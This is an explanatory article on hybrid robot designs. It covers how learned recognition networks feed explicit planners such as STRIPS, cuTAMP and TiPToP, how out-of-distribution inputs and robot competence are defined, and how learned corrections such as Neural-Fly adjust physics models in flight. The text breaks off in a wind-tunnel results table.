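# Robots that combine learned recognition with explicit models, and whether they can know the limits of their competence

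## What do learned recognition, explicit models and competence mean in a robot?

A robot that works in homes or on streets has to recognise objects it has never seen in exactly that form and predict how its movements will affect them. Engineers mostly use neural networks for recognition. These programs learn from large numbers of examples and can turn a camera image into a label and a position. To predict the effects of its movements, a robot can use an explicit model. This is a representation, written by hand or learned, that a program can query for the outcome of an action before the robot takes it. A hybrid robot uses both trained networks and an explicit model to choose its actions. The main alternative is an end-to-end policy. A policy is the rule that determines a robot's next action from what it senses, and an end-to-end policy is a single trained network that maps sensor readings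 and instructions directly to movements.

Robots of both designs fail. A robot that could tell it was about to fail could stop or call for help. Whether a robot can do that depends a good deal on what "unfamiliar", "uncertain" and "competent" mean, and not all researchers use these words in the same way.

### A mug and a cupboard

Suppose someone tells a robot arm on a kitchen counter to put a mug in a cupboard. In a hybrid, two networks provide information about the mug but not the cupboard. The first takes the camera image and outputs an outline of the mug, a label and a confidence, say 0.96. The second takes the mug's shape and outputs candidate grasps, which are gripper positions and angles similar to those that held objects securely in training.

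A program can use the explicit model to check whether the arm can carry out a grasp. It can compute from the lengths of the arm's links and the limits of its joints whether any combination of joint angles brings the gripper to the back of the shelf. It can also compute from a map of the occupied space whether the elbow would hit the wine glass on the way. Before the arm moves, the program rejects a grasp that scores well but would jam the handle against the door frame, and an engineer can trace why.

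Some facts about the task have little to do with geometry. For example, the door has to be open, and the gripper can hold only one thing. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, introduced a lasting way to represent such facts. Their planner describes every action by its name, its preconditions, and the facts it deletes and adds. For the mug, the action "put mug in cupboard" would have the preconditions "gripper holds mug" and "door open". Applying it deletes "gripper holds mug" and adds "mug in cupboard" and "gripper empty". The planner compares the goal with the current list of facts, picks an action that would reduce the difference, and turns any unmet precondition into a new goal. If the door is closed, it adds "open door" to the plan. The robot doesn't move during planning, because applying an operator only rewrites the list of facts. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish this from executing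 the routine behind the operator, which makes the robot act.

Their design also includes a convention that can make such a model wrong. An earlier theorem-proving system by Cordell Green needed an axiom for everything an action leaves unchanged, for instance that objects stay where they are when the robot drives off. Nilsson and Fikes dropped those axioms and had the planner assume that anything an action's description does not mention stays the same. This greatly reduces the search, but if the elbow tips over the wine glass and nobody listed that among the effects, the planner still treats the glass as upright.

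An end-to-end policy has none of these parts. It repeatedly takes in images and the instruction and outputs small movements, until the mug is on the shelf or has been dropped. If the arm steers round the wine glass, it does so because training favoured movements of that kind. The policy has no separate component that a program could query to check whether the elbow will clear the glass.

The line between the designs does not quite coincide with the line between learned and hand-written. A world model, in current usage, is a learned explicit model that predicts future observations or states from actions, and a robot that consults one before moving has an explicit model even though nobody wrote it. (For Nilsson and Fikes a "world model" was the list of facts itself, which can confuse anyone who goes back to the older papers.)

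### From Shakey to vision-language-action models

The hybrid's ancestor is Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1966 to 1972. Its explicit model combined a grid map with logical statements, such as which room a box was in, and a program called STRIPS used the statements to plan. Another program, PLANEX, detected when a step had gone wrong and replanned from there, reusing what it could of the old plan. Recognition was the weak part. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, report that the robot worked in half a dozen rooms containing large blocks, painted so that their edges showed up on a low-resolution television camera. The rooms also had dark baseboards, which the robot used to correct its estimate of its own position. A real kitchen would not be prepared in this way. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey The Robot*, credits it with only "a limited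 ability to perceive and model its environment". In the 1980s Rodney Brooks at MIT took the opposite approach, aiming for insect-like robots built from simple behaviours, without a symbolic description that needs rewriting whenever the world changes. Shakey's planning methods have lasted better than its vision, and Kuipers and colleagues report that most modern planners still use STRIPS rules or their derivatives.

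Deep neural networks made recognition of unpainted objects practical in the 2010s, and engineers added them to their existing planners and controllers. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 438 articles, describes a phase from 2018 to 2021 in which large pretrained networks for images and language entered robots in this supporting role, while a hand-engineered pipeline still determined what the robot did. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) came next. A VLA is an end-to-end policy built on a network pretrained on images and text and then trained on robot data. The survey's examples include RT-1, which learned from more than 130,000 recorded robot runs, RT-2, which mixed robot data with material from the web, and GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoid robots. Engineers also kept building hybrids. The survey lists SayPlan, a 2023 system in which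 a language model plans over an explicit three-dimensional map of a scene, and describes its phases as overlapping.

The survey also repeats the common view that control based on a mathematical model works efficiently in structured, predictable settings but needs reprogramming when the setting changes, while learning adapts but needs a lot of data and computation. This compares hand-programmed robots with robots that learn, and does not address how well a robot that combines both approaches would perform.

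### How a kitchen can depart from the training data

A network's training distribution is the range and frequency of the situations its training data came from, for example which mugs appeared, in what light, and how often next to the kettle. An input is out of distribution, or OOD, when it comes from a different distribution. Training produces a function from an input *x*, here the camera image, to the right answer *y*, here the object's label. The function tends to work as long as new pairs of *x* and *y* come from the same joint distribution as the training pairs. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways this condition can fail.

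In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but the right answer for any given input, *p*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. For example, an arm trained on photographs of kitchens by day now tidies up at night, when mugs look different but should still be labelled "mug". In a label shift, the proportions of the answers, *p*(*y*), change, but each kind of object looks as it did before, so *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. If most drinking vessels in the training homes were mugs but this household drinks from glasses, a network that learned to label blurry shapes "mug" will be wrong more often.

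Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer. Let *y* now be whether a grasp holds. After a year, the gripper's rubber pads have worn smooth, and a grasp that once held a mug now slips, though the image is the same. Sinha and colleagues remark that the usual ways of quantifying a model's uncertainty on OOD inputs generally apply only to covariate shifts. Worn pads illustrate why, because the image shows no sign of the wear.

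Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class for which the network has no label. For example, a network that can answer only "mug", "bowl" or "plate" cannot label a gravy boat correctly.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the situation, and more training data would not remove it. If a mug stands half behind the kettle with its handle out of view, training on more photographs of mugs will not show which way the handle points, though moving the camera would. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network learned, and relevant data would reduce it. For example, the network may be uncertain about an enamel camping cup only because the training set had none.

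Such gaps can exist without any shift. Sinha and colleagues point out that a network may do badly on rare inputs even when the training and test distributions are identical, because a finite training set represents those inputs poorly. For example, upside-down mugs can belong to the training distribution but appear only twice in the training set.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain, about to fail

Whether an input is unfamiliar, whether a prediction is uncertain and whether the robot will fail are separate questions. The answers often go together, since an unfamiliar mug may well produce an uncertain prediction and then be dropped, but any one of them can be "yes" while the other two are "no".

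A network can correctly recognize an object unlike anything in its training data. For example, it might label a lime-green mug covered in glitter "mug" with high confidence, and the robot would correctly put it in the cupboard. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened standard test photographs of animals and vehicles in steps. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. A system that rejected every photograph at factor 2 as unfamiliar would discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

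Suppose the robot sees a small stoneware cup without a handle. The training data included hundreds like it, some labeled "mug" and some labeled "bowl", so the network correctly splits its confidence about evenly. The arm picks the cup up the same way in either case and puts it on the same shelf, so the task succeeds even though the prediction is uncertain. The input is still familiar, and Li and colleagues stress that uncertainty about which label fits is different from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A network can also be confident about an unfamiliar input. One trained only to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so it may label a dog "truck" with full confidence.

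In the last case, the robot grips a plain white mug. The network was trained on thousands of similar mugs and labels this one correctly with a confidence of 0.99. But the mug has a film of washing-up liquid on it, so it slides out of the gripper and breaks.

Networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs. One that Guérin and colleagues used got 127 of its own 50,000 training images wrong. They also simulated a perfect detector of OOD inputs, which they could do because they knew the true origin of every test image, to see how many of the network's errors it would catch. In the 18 experiments where the OOD images came from new classes, the most favorable case for such a detector, the median was less than 93%. The errors it missed were on images from the ordinary test set, which a perfect OOD detector accepts by definition. It missed more when the OOD images came from altered conditions or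 deliberate attacks.

Guérin and colleagues conclude from this that a safety monitor should try to detect the network's errors directly. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which its output *f*(*x*) equals the true answer, and they want monitors judged by how well they reject everything outside it. Li and colleagues instead want to establish whether an input comes from a different distribution, which they say existing methods fail to do. Detecting errors is the more useful goal for a robot, but it would not have saved the white mug, because no network made a mistake in that case.

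### Competence belongs to the whole robot

A rule that a robot should act on in-distribution inputs and refuse out-of-distribution (OOD) ones would be hard to apply. Sinha and colleagues write that there is "no generally-agreed-upon precise definition of what makes data OOD", and the literature uses the term inconsistently. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, first defines OOD data as inputs that differ significantly from the training distribution, then describes them as scenarios or classes that the model has not encountered in training. An upside-down mug missing from the training set would fit the second description but not the first. Guérin and colleagues found published tests using "OOD" for new classes, for changed conditions such as rain or blur, and for images that an attacker had altered to cause a confident error. They also cite work suggesting that, in a strict geometric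 sense, even ordinary test images lie outside the training data, which would leave the training images as the only clear members of the distribution. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers investigated several of these problems independently although the concepts overlap, which explains some of the inconsistency.

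Sinha and colleagues therefore also ask, alongside the question about distributions, where a particular model's individual predictions deserve confidence. They call this the functional uncertainty perspective. It requires a measure of performance, because assessing competence means specifying what the competence is at. The measure may be generic, such as the gap between predicted and true probabilities, or specific to a task, such as how well a drone lands. If the measure is the landing, the assessment covers the whole robot as well as its network, and competence means how reliably the robot achieves a task in given conditions.

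Sinha and colleagues' main example is a delivery drone with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Its detector might miss a distant bird of an unknown breed or a nearby tree, but missing the tree is much more likely to cause a collision. In the kitchen, a two-centimetre error in the mug's position is harmless on a bare counter but can break a wine glass on a crowded one. Other parts of a robot can also catch a bad output. For a home arm under an end-to-end policy, Sinha and colleagues suggest comparing the policy's grasp with one computed by more classical techniques.

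The usual tests of a network treat images as independent draws, but a robot's inputs arrive in sequence and from one place. The training photographs came from many kitchens in shuffled order, while the arm works in one kitchen under one lamp. If that lamp makes the network miss white mugs, it will miss them every evening. One missed frame may do no harm, but forty in a row would. The robot's own behaviour can also shift its inputs away from the training data. Sinha and colleagues imagine a drone that learned how others react to it from slow, conservative flights. Once it flies aggressively, its predictions of their reactions become dangerously inaccurate.

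The case is persuasive, but it comes from a position paper with no experiments, and the drone and the home arm are both imaginary. The system-level view also makes competence harder to measure. Engineers can score an object detector on a fixed set of photographs, but a robot's competence may change whenever someone replaces the gripper, rearranges the shelves or asks for different chores. In one of the paper's examples, a policy trained for the best average over ten household tasks may sacrifice floor-sweeping, which makes it a poor fit for a family that mostly wants its floors swept.

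In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) show that the idea can nonetheless be used in practice. They train a policy with a guaranteed bound on its performance over the training distribution, and they treat a violation of that bound in new environments as evidence that the robot is operating OOD. By this standard, new wallpaper doesn't matter unless the robot arm starts dropping things. However, the evidence takes a handful of trials to build up, so the robot may break some mugs before the shift is detected.

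With an end-to-end policy, the network is nearly the robot's whole decision-making system, so its errors lead more directly to robot failures, though worn pads or a stuck hinge can also cause failures. In a hybrid, a wrong label has to pass through a planner before it can do any damage, and the planner may stop it or build an entire plan on it.

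## How does a planner act on what a network recognises?

To plan how to put a mug in a cupboard, a planner needs a list of objects with their shapes and positions rather than raw pixels, a goal it can test, and a description of what each of the robot arm's actions requires and changes. In many recent hybrids, trained networks derive the objects and the goal from a photograph and a sentence, and engineers write the descriptions of the actions. The planner then searches for movements that would reach the goal in the scene as the networks described it.

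### Predicates, operators and the numbers they need

A predicate is a property of an object, or a relation between objects, that is true or false, such as On(*a*, *b*) for "*a* is on *b*". Naming the objects turns it into a fact, such as On(mug, shelf), and a list of facts describes the state of the kitchen. An operator, as in STRIPS, describes a type of action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold first) and its effects (the facts it makes true or false). The most widely used notation for predicates and operators today is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

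Operators are action templates that let a planner describe many possible actions briefly. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, a survey by Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), gives the example of a robot with a pizza and a book. Five variables record where the robot and the two objects are, what the robot holds and whether the pizza is cooked. Their values can combine in 600 ways, and that number grows exponentially as variables are added. Yet one "pick" template covers every object and location, because it includes only the few facts involved in picking something up.

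Facts alone do not determine whether an arm can do something. In another of the survey's examples, a robot has to put a pot on a burner. It can usually pick up the pot and place it there, but if a kettle is already on the burner, there is no safe position for the pot, and the robot has to move the kettle first. Task and motion planning therefore searches jointly for a sequence of steps and for the grasps, positions and paths that make each step physically possible.

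*Differentiable GPU-Parallelized Task and Motion Planning* (Shen, Garrett and colleagues, 2024) introduced a planner of this kind called cuTAMP. Its Pick and Place operators appear below with their most important constraints, where *o* is an object, *p* its position and orientation, *g* a grasp, *s* a surface and *q* a set of joint angles for the arm.

| | Pick(*o*, *g*, *p*, *q*) | Place(*o*, *g*, *p*, *s*, *q*) |
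|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | HandEmpty(), AtConf(*q*), AtPlacement(*o*, *p*) | Holding(*o*, *g*), AtConf(*q*) |
| Constraints | Kin(*q*, *o*, *g*, *p*), Grasp(*o*, *g*), CFreeHold(*o*, *g*, *q*) | Kin(*q*, *o*, *g*, *p*), StablePlace(*o*, *p*, *s*), CFreePlace(*o*, *p*) |
| Becomes true | Holding(*o*, *g*) | HandEmpty(), AtPlacement(*o*, *p*), On(*o*, *s*) |
| Becomes false | HandEmpty(), AtPlacement(*o*, *p*) | Holding(*o*, *g*) |

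AtConf(*q*) means the arm is at joint angles *q*. Place requires Holding, and only Pick makes Holding true, so any plan that moves the mug to the shelf has to pick it up first. Two more operators move the arm from one set of joint angles to another, MoveFree with an empty gripper and MoveHold with a full one.

The constraints restrict the numbers. Kin requires the joint angles *q* to put the gripper exactly where grasp *g* requires for an object at *p*. Grasp requires a valid grasp for that object, StablePlace requires a stable resting position on the surface, and the two conditions beginning with CFree require that there are no collisions. Each constraint has a function *J*ᵢ that measures how far a set of numbers *x* is from meeting it, and *x* passes if *J*ᵢ(*x*) is no larger than a small tolerance *ε*ᵢ. For Kin, the function is the gap between where the gripper would be and where the grasp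 requires it.

Garrett and colleagues limit their survey to problems in which the outcome of every action is certain, the robot knows the full state of the world, and every object consists of rigid parts of known shape. No real kitchen meets these conditions. In a hybrid system, networks estimate the objects and their shapes, and the planner usually treats these estimates as correct.

### Crackers, two trays and a soda can

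*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) connects cuTAMP to four pretrained networks without training any of them on the robot. In the main example, a Franka arm with a stereo camera on its wrist receives the instruction "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". The table holds two trays, two packets of peanut butter crackers and several similar-looking snacks. A can of Sprite blocks every grasp of the left packet.

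The arm moves to a viewing position, and the camera takes one pair of images. A network called FoundationStereo estimates the distance to every visible point from the differences between the two images. A program then uses the camera's calibration and the arm's joint angles to convert these distances into a cloud of points in the robot's workspace. Shen and colleagues found that the network produced cleaner results than the camera's own software, particularly on transparent, shiny or textureless surfaces.

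A second network, M2T2, takes the point cloud and proposes grasps, each with a confidence score. In this scene it found grasps for the trays and the can, but for only one of the packets. If an object has no proposed grasps, the planner later uses a simple rule to generate grasps from above.

Meanwhile, a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and outputs text, interprets the instruction. The system sends the image to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 once, with a prompt to name up to 25 relevant objects, mark each with a box, and translate the instruction into facts built from the available predicates. TiPToP originally had only one predicate for this purpose, On. The model identified the correct brand of snack, interpreted "each tray" as one packet per tray, and returned On(right crackers, right tray) and On(left crackers, left tray). The planner works towards those two facts and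 never uses the instruction itself. If the model had chosen the cheese crackers, the planner could have served them without detecting the mistake.

A fourth network, SAM-2, traces the outline of each object inside its box. The program uses the outlines to decide which points belong to which object and assigns each grasp to the nearest object. It also fills in the sides that the camera cannot see. By default it extends the visible points downwards and wraps them in a convex hull, the tightest shape without any dents. This is quick and usually makes objects slightly too large, which keeps the arm at a distance, but it also fills in the inner curve of a banana. Another network can reconstruct the full shape instead, but it takes about ten seconds per object.

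A symbolic planner first lists many plan skeletons, which are sequences of operators that specify the objects but leave the numbers open. For one packet, a skeleton might be MoveFree, Pick(crackers), MoveHold, Place(crackers, tray), with the grasp, final position, joint angles and paths still to be found. The shorter skeletons move only the two packets, and longer ones also move the can.

For each skeleton, cuTAMP generates a large batch of candidate solutions, which its designers call particles. A particle contains one value for every open number except, in practice, the paths. The planner draws grasps from M2T2's proposals and placements from the surface of the tray, then computes joint angles that fit them. At first most particles violate something, so cuTAMP improves them by reducing a total cost:

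*J*(*x*) = Σ *λ*ᵢ *J*ᵢ(*x*) + Σ *μ*ₖ *C*ₖ(*x*)

The first sum measures violations of the constraints. The second measures quantities to be minimised, such as the distance between objects in a packing task, and the weights *λ*ᵢ and *μ*ₖ set the balance. Because the functions are differentiable, the planner can calculate how a small change to each number would affect the total, then adjust all the numbers to lower it. A graphics processor does this for the whole batch at once. A particle counts as a solution only if every constraint is within its tolerance, however low the total is.

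A large batch helps because many starting points lead to dead ends, where no small change helps. Shen and colleagues tested this in the cuTAMP study by having the planner pack five awkwardly shaped blocks into a tight space. Each particle had 90 numbers. Sampling without optimisation never solved the problem in 50 attempts. With optimisation, cuTAMP succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts with 512 particles and in all 50 with 4,096, in about 12 seconds on average. The robot needs only one solution, but even after the researchers had tuned the weights, only about 0.3% of the optimised particles were solutions.

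For the crackers, every skeleton that picks up the left packet without first moving the can fails. The can's position is fixed in these skeletons, and all the feasible grasps of the packet collide with it, so CFreeHold fails whatever values the other numbers take. The longer skeleton moves the can first, so the can's new position is one of the open numbers. The optimiser can put the can on a free part of the table. This makes the packet accessible, and some particles then meet every constraint.

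cuTAMP tries skeletons in order of promise until one works, so it does not have to deduce that the can is in the way, and TiPToP has no predicate for that. To rank the skeletons, cuTAMP counts how many of the initial particles meet each constraint and applies a large penalty for any constraint that none of them meet. In a test with a bookshelf, this ranking favoured skeletons that removed an obstacle before inserting the books. The robot could also have fitted the books in around the obstacle, but far fewer combinations of values would have worked.

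This search usually cannot prove that a skeleton is impossible. If thousands of particles all fail the same constraint, cuTAMP sets aside other skeletons containing the same combination, and occasionally samples that combination again in case it missed a solution. *The State of Robot Motion Generation* (Bekris et al., 2024) points out that choosing the sequence first often leads to infeasible plans, because the facts do not capture enough of the constraints. A planner can instead work out individual movements before putting them in order, but it may waste time on movements that no useful plan contains.

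Once TiPToP has a particle that works, a separate motion planner computes collision-free paths between the particle's joint angles and sets the speed at each moment. If the planner can't find such paths, TiPToP tries another particle. It may also relax the collision thresholds, and objects whose oversized hulls overlap at the start don't count as colliding until one of them moves. These adjustments let the robot work with imperfect shape estimates, but they make "collision-free" a weaker condition than it appears to be in the operators.

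A controller then follows the path, typically keeping the gripper within 5 millimetres of it. TiPToP runs the plan open-loop, without using new images to adjust it. If someone moves a tray after the photograph, the arm will put the crackers where the tray used to be. TiPToP also cannot retry a failed grasp, and grasping caused more than half of the failures that Shen and colleagues traced.

### Language models that choose, write or constrain

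TiPToP uses its vision-language model to set the goal and its planner to choose the sequence of actions. Other systems give a language model more of the work.

In SayCan, from 2022, a language model selects from a set of trained skills. *LLM-GROP* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains that SayCan combines the model with affordance functions, which estimate whether an action is feasible in the current situation. A user can ask for breakfast without specifying any steps. However, selecting a skill does not determine which grasp to use. A robot may pick up a mug by the rim and then be unable to place it in the cupboard because the gripper does not fit under the upper shelf. cuTAMP would reject that grasp during planning, because Pick and Place share the same grasp, *g*.

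Code as Policies, from the same period, has a language model write a short program that calls functions for perception and control. A program can include loops and arithmetic, so it can express "put each mug ten centimetres to the left of the last one" more easily than a list of skills can. But unless the program calls a planner or some other geometric check, an impossible movement may go undetected until the robot tries it. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) lists newer systems, including MAESTRO and TIGeR, that give the model tools for geometry, planning or control.

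The same paper describes three failures in chains of VLA skills, where each skill worked in isolation. A robot with one skill for opening a cupboard and another for inserting a mug may still fail to put the mug away, because the first skill might leave the door only half open. In a planner, an operator's preconditions specify what an earlier step must achieve, but they help only if someone included the relevant one.

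A language model can also supply constraints and leave the search to a planner. Zhang and colleagues' robot, for instance, receives the request "set up dinner table with a fork, knife and plate", which does not specify where anything goes. The language model produces relations, such as the fork to the left of the plate and the knife to the right. The system then converts these into positions on the table and checks whether the robot can reach them. Since the robot has to drive between tables, it also uses overhead images to estimate where it could stand to manipulate each object.

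The robot completed 84.4% of the real-world trials, but human judges rated its performance below that of experienced waiters. The planner in such a system can determine whether a fork fits to the left of the plate, but it has no independent way to check that forks belong there, so a mistake about how to set a table goes into the plan uncorrected.

### Trained policies as the planner's actions

An operator can call a trained policy instead of running a path computed by a motion planner, as long as the policy usually produces the operator's stated effects. This is attractive for actions whose physics is hard to write down, such as folding a cloth or opening a stiff drawer. Shen and colleagues suggest extending TiPToP this way. Each policy would need its own preconditions and effects so the planner could determine when to use it.

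*SkipVLA* (Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more limited combination, in which a motion planner moves the arm through free space and a VLA takes over for grasping and placing. The planner computes the paths but does not search over alternative sequences of steps, as cuTAMP does. An added predictor uses the VLA's existing vision and language network to choose the position where each planned movement should end. On 13 simulated tasks and three with a real arm, this made the robot up to 2.5 times faster at the same success rate.

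For a robot that drives around a house, *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) adds task decomposition and a completion check. The robot's readings of its own body trigger the check, which determines whether a manipulation step is finished before the planner drives the robot to the next place. Despite its name, the "Motion Planning Model" in *H-VLA* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a trained network that generates movements, not an explicit planner.

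*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search over operators with learned rules. The system, BISON, starts with a set of operators, a function that converts the robot's observations into facts, and demonstrations that each come with a goal. It works backwards from each demonstration's goal to find which facts made each action useful, then replaces the particular objects with variables. One resulting rule is that if the robot is holding *x* at location *l*, and the goal requires *x* to be at *l*, the robot should place *x* there. A small neural network, trained on the same demonstrations, carries out the chosen action.

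Such rules apply to any number of objects. BISON could solve problems with 10,000 relevant objects in under a minute when it didn't have to carry out the movements. But the method assumes that any solution at the level of facts can be turned into movements, and this assumption easily fails. With the soda can in the way, "Pick up the left packet and place it on the tray" is still a valid solution in terms of Holding and On, but no arm movement achieves it. An engineer would have to add a predicate for obstruction, or the low-level network would have to deal with the can by itself.

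A person can also perform a step that the robot lacks the skill for. In *TANDEM* (2026), a vision-language model creates "magic operators" for steps that a human carries out by remote control. If the robot cannot open a box, the model can add the predicate IsOpen and an operator that makes it true, and the planner then includes the new step. The approach is meant to collect demonstrations for fine-tuning a VLA only where the robot needs them.

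### Learning predicates and operators

Writing operators by hand takes expertise, and an omission, such as the unlisted wine glass in the cupboard example, can spoil a plan. *Macro-Operator Generation and Predicate Selection for TAMP Operator Learning* (2026) calls reliance on hand-written operators nearly universal in tightly integrated task and motion planning systems. Researchers have been trying for some time to learn operators instead. In *Learning Symbolic Operators for Task and Motion Planning* (2021), the learned operators predict an action's effects from facts and objects alone, ignoring continuous choices such as the exact grasp. This makes skeletons quick to generate, but a second search must then check whether any continuous choices make them feasible.

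More recent methods also learn the predicates. *SkillWrapper* (2025) starts with skills whose inner workings are hidden and no predefined predicates or operators, and learns both in a form that an ordinary planner can use. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write the full PDDL description from one demonstration, a task description and a list of action names. The system then corrects the result in stages, first for syntax, then for meaning, then by testing its execution. When an image does not show clearly whether a relation holds, the model can call geometric tools.

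*ExoPredicator* (2025) has a model propose candidate predicates, then selects the set that best helps a planner find, with little computation, plans similar to successful demonstrations. This favours predicates that were useful in those demonstrations. A predicate for "glass is upright" might not be selected if no demonstration involved knocking over a glass or having to avoid one.

A robot also has to determine whether a learned predicate is currently true. TANDEM gives a vision-language model an observation and a definition such as "*x* is open", and the model returns 1 for true or 0 for false. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026) instead trains one policy to generate both movements and predictions of which predicates those movements will make true. In both cases, part of the explicit model depends on training data. If a classifier has seen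 few cupboards with sliding doors, it may report that a half-closed one is open. The robot would then hit the door with the mug it was putting away, even though the planner's logic was correct. A 0 or 1 also doesn't show how close the decision was.

### What changes for a new goal, skill or robot

The argument that these hybrids adapt well rests on two claims. The stronger one is that a planner can recombine known skills for a new goal with no further training or programming. TiPToP did not need a routine for moving soda cans away from crackers, because it had Pick and Place and its search found an order and a set of positions that worked. The claim holds only for goals that the planner's predicates can express and its operators can reach. TiPToP's only goal predicate is On, so it would have to translate "put the mug upside down on the shelf" as On(mug, shelf), which an upright mug would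 also satisfy.

The other claim is that a new skill or robot requires changes to only a few parts of the system. Shen and colleagues tested this by teaching TiPToP to wipe a whiteboard. They added the predicates IsEraser and IsCleaned and extended the prompt so that the vision-language model could use them in goals. They then wrote a Wipe operator, which requires the robot to be holding an eraser and marks the surface as clean afterwards, and a controller that uses the vision-language model to locate the writing and moves the eraser back and forth over it. The work took less than a day and left the existing perception and execution infrastructure unchanged.

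The planner could combine the new skill with the old ones when given the instruction "erase the whiteboard and put everything into the bowl". Nobody had to tell the robot to pick up the eraser before wiping, because the precondition for wiping implies it. But the planner records the board as clean based on the operator's effect, so it would do the same if the eraser had left a smear.

A change of robot mainly affects the geometry. In simulation, Shen and colleagues had the planner cuTAMP work out how to press several buttons, some of which a Franka arm could not reach. Without being told, cuTAMP found that the Franka needed to pick up a stick and use it, while a UR5 arm, which has a longer reach, could press the same buttons directly.

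Moving TiPToP to a real UR5e arm that already had a controller took two to three hours. The researchers supplied a description of the arm's links and joints, a set of spheres approximating its shape for collision checks, and a configuration file for the motion planner. They also wrote code to connect the new camera and controller. They did not have to collect demonstrations, whereas VLAs typically need substantial data from the particular type of robot.

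The networks kept their old weights, but their input changed. The UR5e's camera supplied infrared images instead of the colour images used on the Franka, and the depth estimates became noisier, especially on transparent and shiny objects. The planner could calculate the new arm's reach precisely, but its estimate of where the glass was could be less accurate than before.

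## How does learning correct a model of physics while the robot moves?

Once a planner has chosen a path, a controller has to turn it into motor commands, and for that it needs a model of forces. Engineers know the masses and joints of a robot arm well enough to keep its gripper within millimetres of the path. A drone in wind is harder. Its weight and thrust are easy to write down, but the push of the air depends on the wind, the drone's speed and tilt, and the swirl from its own propellers. One kind of hybrid therefore keeps the equations that engineers trust and learns the remainder:

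acceleration = known model(state, action) + learned correction(state, conditions)

The state is what the robot measures about itself, such as position, speed and tilt. The action is the motor command. The conditions are things like wind or payload that the robot usually has no sensor for.

### A drone that sinks at hover thrust

A 1 kg drone needs 9.81 newtons (N) of thrust to balance its weight and hover. At that thrust, the known model predicts zero acceleration. If the sensors show the drone accelerating downwards at 0.5 m/s², the model is missing a downward force. Force equals mass times acceleration, so the missing force is 1 kg × 0.5 m/s² = 0.5 N, and the controller adds 0.5 N of thrust to cancel it. The drone then stops gaining downward speed, but it keeps the speed it already had, so ordinary feedback on height has to bring it back up.

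The measurement gives the size of the missing force but not its cause. A downdraught of 0.5 N would produce it, and so would a forgotten 54-gram parcel under the drone. The cause hardly matters in a hover, because the downdraught needs a correction of 0.50 N and the parcel 0.53 N. It matters in a fast turn, because only the parcel makes the drone harder to accelerate in every direction.

The estimate also arrives late, because a controller works out acceleration from noisy measurements and smoothing the noise takes time. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) identifies this delay in two established methods, INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamics inversion) and L1 adaptive control. Both estimate the missing force directly, without modelling where it comes from. On a tight figure-eight, the drone's speed and tilt keep changing,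 so the force of the air has changed again by the time the estimate is ready.

### Neural-Fly: features learned beforehand, coefficients updated in flight

Neural-Fly reduces the delay by learning in advance how the force of the air varies with the drone's motion. It represents the missing force *f* as a product:

*f*(*x*, *w*) ≈ *φ*(*x*) *a*(*w*)

Here *x* is the drone's state and *w* is the wind. A neural network, trained before the flight, computes the features *φ*(*x*). The controller predicts the force by multiplying these features by 12 coefficients, *a*, which it updates during the flight. When the drone tilts, the features and the predicted force change before any new measurement of the air's effect.

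O'Connell and colleagues trained the network on 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds from 0 to 6.1 m/s. They subtracted the forces in the known model from the force implied by the measured acceleration, and the network learned the remainder. In each round of training, they fitted the coefficients to one batch of data from a single wind, then adjusted the network so that the same coefficients also worked on a second batch from that wind. This favours features that become accurate after a quick refit of the coefficients, which the controller also does in flight.

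Drones lean into the wind, so a network could infer the wind speed from the tilt in its training data and encode it in the features, leaving little for the coefficients to represent. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second network to identify the wind from the features alone, and penalised the first network when the second could do so easily.

During the flight, the coefficients change at the rate

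d*a*/d*t* = −*λa* − *Pφ*ᵀ*R*⁻¹(*φa* − *y*) + *Pφ*ᵀ*s*

The first term pulls the coefficients gently back towards zero. The middle term reduces the gap between the predicted force *φa* and the measured force *y*, and the last responds to *s*, which combines the drone's errors in position and velocity. *R* reflects how noisy the measurements are, and *P* scales how fast each coefficient changes. Suppose that, in one direction, two features have the values 2 and 1 and their coefficients are 0.1 and 0.3, so the predicted force is 0.5 N. If the measured force is 0.7 N, the middle term raises both coefficients. If *P* weights both equally, the first rises twice as fast because its feature's value is twice as large.

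The researchers tested this in a wind tunnel, where a 2.6 kg drone flew a figure-eight 2.5 metres wide about once every six seconds. The table gives the drone's average distance from the intended path in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
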